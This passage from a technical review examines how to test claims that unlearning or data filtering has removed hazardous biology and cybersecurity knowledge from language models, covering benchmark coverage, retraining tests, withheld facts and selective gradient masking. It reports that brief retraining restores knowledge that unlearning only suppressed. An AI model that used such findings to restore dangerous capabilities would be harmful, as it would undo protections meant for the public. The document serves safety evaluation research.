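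The argument for writing a corpus from the questions is that testing an algorithm requires a known target. If the corpus states every answer and the score stays high after unlearning, the method has failed. With coverage of only 10–15%, the same score would not prove that the method had failed. Similarly, Jha and colleagues consider comparisons of algorithms on a fixed forget set valid only for that set.

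That defence works for Sondej and colleagues' claims about how well their algorithms make a model forget chosen facts and how easily the model relearns them, but not for claims about biology or cybersecurity as a whole. Holding back some facts from the corpus would at least show how far the removal spreads.

Writing out a whole domain this way would be a much larger task. Sondej and Yang estimate that full safety in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning "orders of magnitude more facts" than their experiments did. They consider the existing WMDP corpora a poor starting point because most of the text is benign, and expect that better ones would take experts a great deal of work to create. Publishing a forget corpus that listed every hazardous fact would also be dangerous, since attackers could use it as a manual.

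## What would show that a whole domain has been removed?

Li and colleagues introduced RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, make a similar claim for pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on a subject from the data before training begins. They write that their filtered models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge". According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights openly.

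Claims that a whole domain has been removed are about everything a model knows on the subject, but the main evidence for them is a score on a few hundred or a few thousand questions. How well the score supports the claim depends partly on how much of the subject the questions cover.

### What a low score supports

Suppose a method lowers a model's score to 25% on a benchmark with four options per question. If coverage is high, the score is good evidence that the model no longer answers questions about facts in the corpus. It is weak evidence that the model has lost the rest of the domain, which neither the corpus nor the questions mention.

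If the forget corpus covers few of the evaluation questions, the score can't fall far unless the removal spreads to questions the corpus doesn't cover. The uncovered questions are therefore a held-out test of how far the removal spreads. But a model that could no longer answer any question on the subject would get the same score, so researchers also need harmless questions on closely related topics to check whether the model lost more than the targeted knowledge.

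If nobody has measured coverage, a score near chance could come from removing facts in the forget corpus or from spillover to facts outside it, so the score supports only a claim about the benchmark. On WMDP, a score near chance probably results mainly from removing facts in the corpus in biology, and mainly from spillover in cybersecurity.

Chance-level accuracy on uncovered questions would not rule out some remaining knowledge. At 15% coverage, about 1,690 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions are uncovered. If a model got exactly 25% of them right, it could still know up to about 2% of the answers (at 95% confidence), assuming it guesses on the rest. That limit applies to questions like the ones in the benchmark. Extending it to all of cybersecurity would require a random sample of the domain, and WMDP's questions are not one.

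### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A low score can also mean that the model has the knowledge but no longer expresses it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. They start from a strict definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

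$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They unlearn five groups of 157 facts each, retrain the model on four of the groups, and test it on the fifth. The facts are meant to be independent, so retraining on four groups should not teach the model the fifth. If the model can then answer questions about the fifth group, that knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

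They ran the test on four datasets, mostly with Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Contents | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Real facts with little connection to one another |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into ten broad categories | Retraining and testing use different categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions | The kind of knowledge that people want to remove |
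| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Facts that are certain to be independent, which the model first has to learn |

WMDP needed heavy pruning because many of its questions are related. Skill questions, such as those asking for a program's output, share templates and draw on similar facts, so training on some would help a model answer others. Deeb and Roger removed these skill questions with a keyword search. They also removed questions whose wording or answers were too similar, including a pair about Empire's Dropbox listener that closely resembles the OneDrive question Hu and colleagues inspected. They deliberately set strict similarity thresholds and acknowledge that most of the discarded questions were not real duplicates.

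The birthdays provide a check on the whole procedure. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after retraining on four groups, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This was the best result from several attempts, so it is a slight overestimate.

Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They limited the strength of each so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to keep. They measured success by the recovery rate:

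$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Every recovery rate was above 88%. These rates slightly overstate how much knowledge was recovered, because correct guesses count towards them. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is still 79% of the original margin above chance. On Years, accuracy recovered even when Deeb and Roger unlearned so aggressively with RMU that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%.

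A coverage gap can't explain these failures. GPT-4o had rewritten the test questions as plain statements, and the methods trained on those statements, so the forget corpus covered every tested fact.

Coverage did affect the scores before retraining. When Deeb and Roger used a related corpus that didn't necessarily contain the tested facts, RMU did better than gradient difference, as one would expect from its wide spillover. They also retrained the version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had unlearned with the original WMDP corpora, and most of the lost accuracy came back. Those corpora probably didn't cover some of the questions, but an answer that returns after training on unrelated facts was never removed, whether or not its question was covered.

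If retraining on some facts did not recover the others, that would be weaker evidence, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, as Deeb and Roger point out. They tried to create such a case by training a model on the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them using only the second half. Accuracy fell to 32% on the birthdays to be forgotten and 72% on the others. Retraining brought it back to 92%, so the test still worked, although they are unsure how far this carries over to natural cases.

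The test also can't be used for skills, because nobody can divide a skill such as writing code into independent facts. It covers only the facts that someone has listed, and it would support a claim about a whole domain only if the group held back for testing included facts that the forget corpus omits.

### Holding back facts

In a domain small enough to list, researchers can leave some facts out of the forget corpus on purpose and see whether the model loses them too. One way to express the result is as a ratio:

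$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{withheld}} - \Delta_{\text{unrelated}}}{\Delta_{\text{included}} - \Delta_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the drop in performance on one group of facts, and the subtraction corrects for general damage, as in Kim and colleagues' measure. A ratio of 0 means the removal does not extend to facts outside the corpus, while a ratio of 1 means the model loses withheld facts as thoroughly as the ones in the corpus.

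The ratio is a proposal, but it can be calculated from two earlier experiments. It is 0.11 both for the facts about invented authors that Kim and colleagues left out of the unlearning request and for Su and colleagues' Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the forget set. Both teams used gradient ascent, so other methods could behave differently, but in these two cases a low score on the listed facts would have been a poor guide to the rest of the subject.

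Work on removing everything about a person or other entity supports the same conclusion. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Ma and colleagues in which many methods designed for this purpose still behaved as if they were removing individual statements. The results in that comparison also depended heavily on the quality of the forget set.

RMU would probably have a much higher ratio, but so would a method that made a model useless for any question about bees. This test therefore also needs harmless questions on nearby topics.

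The choice of withheld facts also affects what the test shows. In the beekeeping case, withholding one fact from each of the three pages tests whether removal spreads within a page's subject. Withholding everything about bee behaviour tests whether removal reaches a subject that the corpus never raises. Only the second test resembles the real problem, in which whole topics are missing from the corpus because nobody thought to search for them.

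### Holding back ways of asking

SUITE, the protocol that Peleg and colleagues used in their *Challenger* experiment, holds back some types of question from training, rather than some of the facts. Its four topics are the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the unlearning method trains on direct and reverse questions about all 25 facts. Indirect questions, which need several steps of reasoning, appear only in the test. Different language models reword the training and test questions, so that a method can't succeed by learning one writer's style.

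For each topic, the protocol also includes 16 levels of questions that the model should still answer, from other facts about the shuttle to distant subjects. The five most distant levels appear only in the test. Two more groups of questions check for superficial triggers. One copies the form of the forget questions, for example by asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. The other uses their vocabulary in a different sense, as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

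These checks found damage that a general test would miss. After training on a simpler dataset without them, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method. RMU disrupted the model's answers when "Challenger" was capitalized but not when it was in lower case.

Most methods did better when trained on SUITE than on the simpler dataset, which contained only direct forget questions. The table gives the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed.

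| Method | Direct and indirect questions | All questions, including reverse ones |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 12% → 4% | 16% → 4% |
| NPO | 28% → 12% | 96% → 12% |
| RMU | 80% → 68% | 100% → 100% |

NPO's large improvement in the last column comes mostly from training on reverse questions, which the simpler dataset lacked. The middle column is a better measure of how removal generalises, because neither dataset included indirect questions. The gains there are smaller, and with only 25 facts, a difference of eight points amounts to two facts.

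After unlearning with Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, the model revealed none of the targeted facts on any of the questions, and its average accuracy on material to keep fell by only 0.6 points. JensUn++ trains the model to reply that it cannot verify the information. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that refusal alone does not establish removal, so a perfect score on SUITE is evidence about the model's answers rather than its weights. Deeb and Roger's test would be a natural next step.

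SUITE provides strong evidence for a claim about 25 facts, but all 25 are in the training data, so it can't support a claim about facts missing from that data.

### Models trained without the domain

The most direct comparison would be with a model that never saw the domain. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats and trained on slightly more of the remaining text to make up the difference.

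Their strong filter drops any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase with more scientific text. Their weak filter works the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase it passes the flagged documents to a trained classifier, which restores about half of them.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
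|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 questions that models can guess from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score about 40% on the full benchmark, well above the 25% that researchers usually treat as complete removal. Much of the difference comes from clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer to 405 questions.

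The fourth test measures how likely the model finds each answer separately, adjusted for length, so the model can't compare the options for clues. The filtered models score close to chance, which is better evidence of ignorance than their multiple-choice results. However, the unfiltered model scores only 11 points above chance, so there was little room for a drop.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice tests. Extra training on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions raised accuracy on the 868 harder questions by only about two points for both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one.

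By this standard, an unlearned model that scores 25–30% on WMDP's biology questions has gone too far, because it does worse than a model that hardly saw the subject. This comparison is rough across different models, but O'Brien and colleagues also compared their own models. They applied circuit breaking, a representation-level method that reroutes activations on forget texts, to the unfiltered model. The resulting model did slightly worse than the filtered one on multiple-choice questions but slightly better when it scored each answer separately. One explanation is that circuit breaking interferes with guessing and leaves more of the knowledge in place than filtering does.

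Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed a domain with a clearer boundary, viral proteins, from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Performance fell on viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, and stayed largely the same on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering does not stop anyone from teaching a model the missing material later, and Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of even their largest model for about $80 of computing time.

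### What the filter missed

The description "trained without the domain" is only as accurate as the filter. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of filter terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget corpus, which were also used to write the benchmark's questions. The filter therefore has a coverage gap too. If a dangerous topic is missing from those papers, documents about it can pass the filter, and the benchmark is unlikely to have questions about it. They acknowledge that they used WMDP as the target and did not try to define the boundary of acceptable knowledge.

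O'Brien and colleagues report that the list catches 98% of relevant documents. Most of the test documents were WMDP papers or rewritten versions of them. The rest were web pages that a language model had judged relevant, but they were drawn from pages the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any. The reported figures are consistent with this, since the list caught 98.02% of 9,782 documents on WMDP papers alone, and adding 1,027 web pages with no misses gives 98.21%, the figure reported for the combined set.

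The share of relevant web pages that the list misses is therefore unknown. About 375 million documents passed the list in the main phase of training. If one in 10,000 of them contained relevant knowledge, about 37,500 documents would, more than the 24,453 papers in the biology forget corpus. Experts or a carefully checked language model could produce a better estimate by judging a random sample of the documents that passed, but the sample would have to be large to find such rare cases.

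### When some of the domain goes unlabelled

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project of Anthropic's Fellows Program, studies a training method that tolerates such misses. The method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the model for the domain to be removed. In one experiment, that part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 units in each feed-forward layer.

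During training, SGTM uses texts labelled as belonging to the domain to update only the reserved part of the model. For texts labelled as safe, it switches that part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled texts train the whole model. After training, SGTM sets the reserved part to zero.

The method relies on unlabelled domain texts also mostly updating the reserved part. They should do so once that part has begun to specialise, because it then helps most with such texts. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients. Like the shared feature in the toy model of RMU, the reserved part responds to what the domain's texts have in common, so it also responds to domain texts that nobody listed.

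To measure how much knowledge escapes, they trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, then asked how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to see to predict Spanish equally well:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens}}$$

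Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses. When Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, their largest model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and larger models leaked less.

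This is encouraging for incomplete forget corpora, but the test was easy. The unlabelled stories were the same kind of text as the labelled ones, and Spanish is easy to tell from English. In a real coverage gap, the missing texts differ from the listed ones. In beekeeping, for example, if someone labelled pages about mites and honey but left every page about bee behaviour unlabelled, some of the knowledge about bee behaviour might not go to the reserved part.

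A second experiment came closer to this. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They measured success by loss, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

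The strict filter raised the loss on biology more than the weak one did, so the model had learned some biology from articles about other subjects. SGTM raised it more than either filter, even though its labels marked only the biology articles. On neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model's loss was between those of the two filtered models, so it had kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Training with SGTM took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

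Dropping every article labelled "biology" therefore doesn't remove all biology from the training data. A developer who used the weak filter as the reference would set too low a standard for removal, while a developer who used the strict filter would also count lost medical knowledge as success.

These models were too small to test on WMDP, so it isn't known how loss on biology articles would translate into answers to hazardous questions. SGTM also has to be part of training from the start. But each run produces two closely matched models, one with the reserved part and one without it, which could be used to test unlearning methods. Researchers could unlearn biology from the intact model using a partial corpus, then compare the result with the model without the reserved part.

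### Matching the claim to the evidence

In their survey, Xu and colleagues call for complete tests. They also say researchers should state, before testing, how much remaining knowledge, lost ability and change to other answers they will accept.

The tests needed depend on how the removal claim is worded. The model can keep facts it could have learned elsewhere if the claim is that documents were removed, but not if the claim is that the facts were removed. To show that a whole domain was removed, the evidence must also cover knowledge in that domain that isn't in the forget corpus.

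| Claim | What the forget corpus must contain | Tests | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We removed these documents." | The documents | Word-for-word continuations and a random sample of questions, with separate scores for facts that other texts also state | A model trained without the documents, which may still know the shared facts |
| "We removed these facts." | Every listed fact | Direct, reverse and indirect questions about each fact, then retraining on some facts and testing the others | A model that never learned the facts from any source |
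| "We removed this domain." | A sample of the domain, with measured coverage and some whole topics held back | Questions written independently of the corpus, with separate scores for covered, uncovered and nearby harmless ones, then retraining and testing on held-back facts | A model trained without the domain, with an estimate of what its filter missed |
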